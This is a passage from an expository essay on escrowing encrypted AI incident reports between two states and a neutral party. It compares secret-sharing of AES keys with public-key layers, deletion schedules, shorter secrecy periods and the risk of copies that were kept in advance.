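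Each holder's piece is as long as the report, so seven holders would store 14 gigabytes in total for a 2-gigabyte report. The depositor also has to deliver the pieces by courier. If it sent them over the internet with ordinary encryption, an eavesdropper could record all seven and decrypt them later.

A more efficient version encrypts the report with AES and splits only the 32-byte report key, again without encrypting that key under any public key. Secrecy then depends on AES, which looks much safer than any public-key method. The best known quantum attack roughly halves a key's effective length, which still leaves a 256-bit key with a large safety margin. The AES attack that Anthropic published in July works only on a version with fewer rounds than the real cipher.

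The depositor would have to be careful with its proofs, though. NIST warns that publishing an elliptic-curve commitment to an AES key exposes the key to quantum computers, and Pedersen's public check values would do the same here.

Sending couriers to seven holders would be too much trouble for the weekly deposits described earlier, but states could use their diplomatic bags for a few serious reports a year. This is probably the best protection for any layer that has to stay secret for thirty years. It also limits the damage from collusion, because *k* holders who pool their pieces get the key to only one report, not the whole archive.

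### Deletion dates and shorter secrets

The holders could agree to destroy their shares after, say, ten years. They would need a separate joint key for each year's reports, because otherwise destroying the shares would make newer reports unreadable along with the old ones.

A deletion takes effect once a blocking group has destroyed its shares. With *k* at five, A's three holders can do this without B's help, and they could do it early to get rid of an embarrassing report. With *k* at four, A needs N to delete its share as well. In either case, someone could still recover the report from old copies of the shares or by breaking the public-key encryption. If the depositor split an AES key instead, destroying enough pieces makes the report unreadable as long as AES remains unbroken.

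A depositor can also ask for a shorter period of secrecy. At the current pace of AI development, the abilities of an unreleased model will be ordinary within a few years. A network layout stops being sensitive when the company rebuilds the network. Few things in an incident report need to stay secret for thirty years, apart from patients' records and perhaps the methods of an intelligence service that helped with the investigation.

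Shorter periods make a large difference. Suppose any one encryption method has a 2% chance each year of falling to a new attack, another invented figure:

| | Broken within 5 years | Broken within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 9.6% | 45% |
| Two unrelated layers | 0.9% | 21% |

A report sealed for five years with one layer of encryption is safer than a report sealed for thirty years with two. The estimate in the second row is also too optimistic, because it assumes the two encryption methods would fail independently. The same AI models can be used to look for attacks on both, and a breakthrough in quantum computing would make attacks on either more practical.

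### Copies that nobody can take back

If cryptographers start to doubt an encryption method in 2035, the holders can wrap every stored report in newer encryption without decrypting it. This protects the reports from anyone who breaks into the archives afterwards. It does not protect copies made earlier, and B has had its copy of the 12 May report since the day A deposited it. B's officials could wrap the official copy, certify that they had done so, and keep a version without the new layer on a disk in another building.

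A could reduce this risk from the start by giving the encrypted text only to N and A's own holders, while B's holders keep key shares and a fingerprint. B would then have to break into an archive before it could attack the encryption. But B would also depend on N to produce the text in an emergency, and on N's archive surviving for thirty years.
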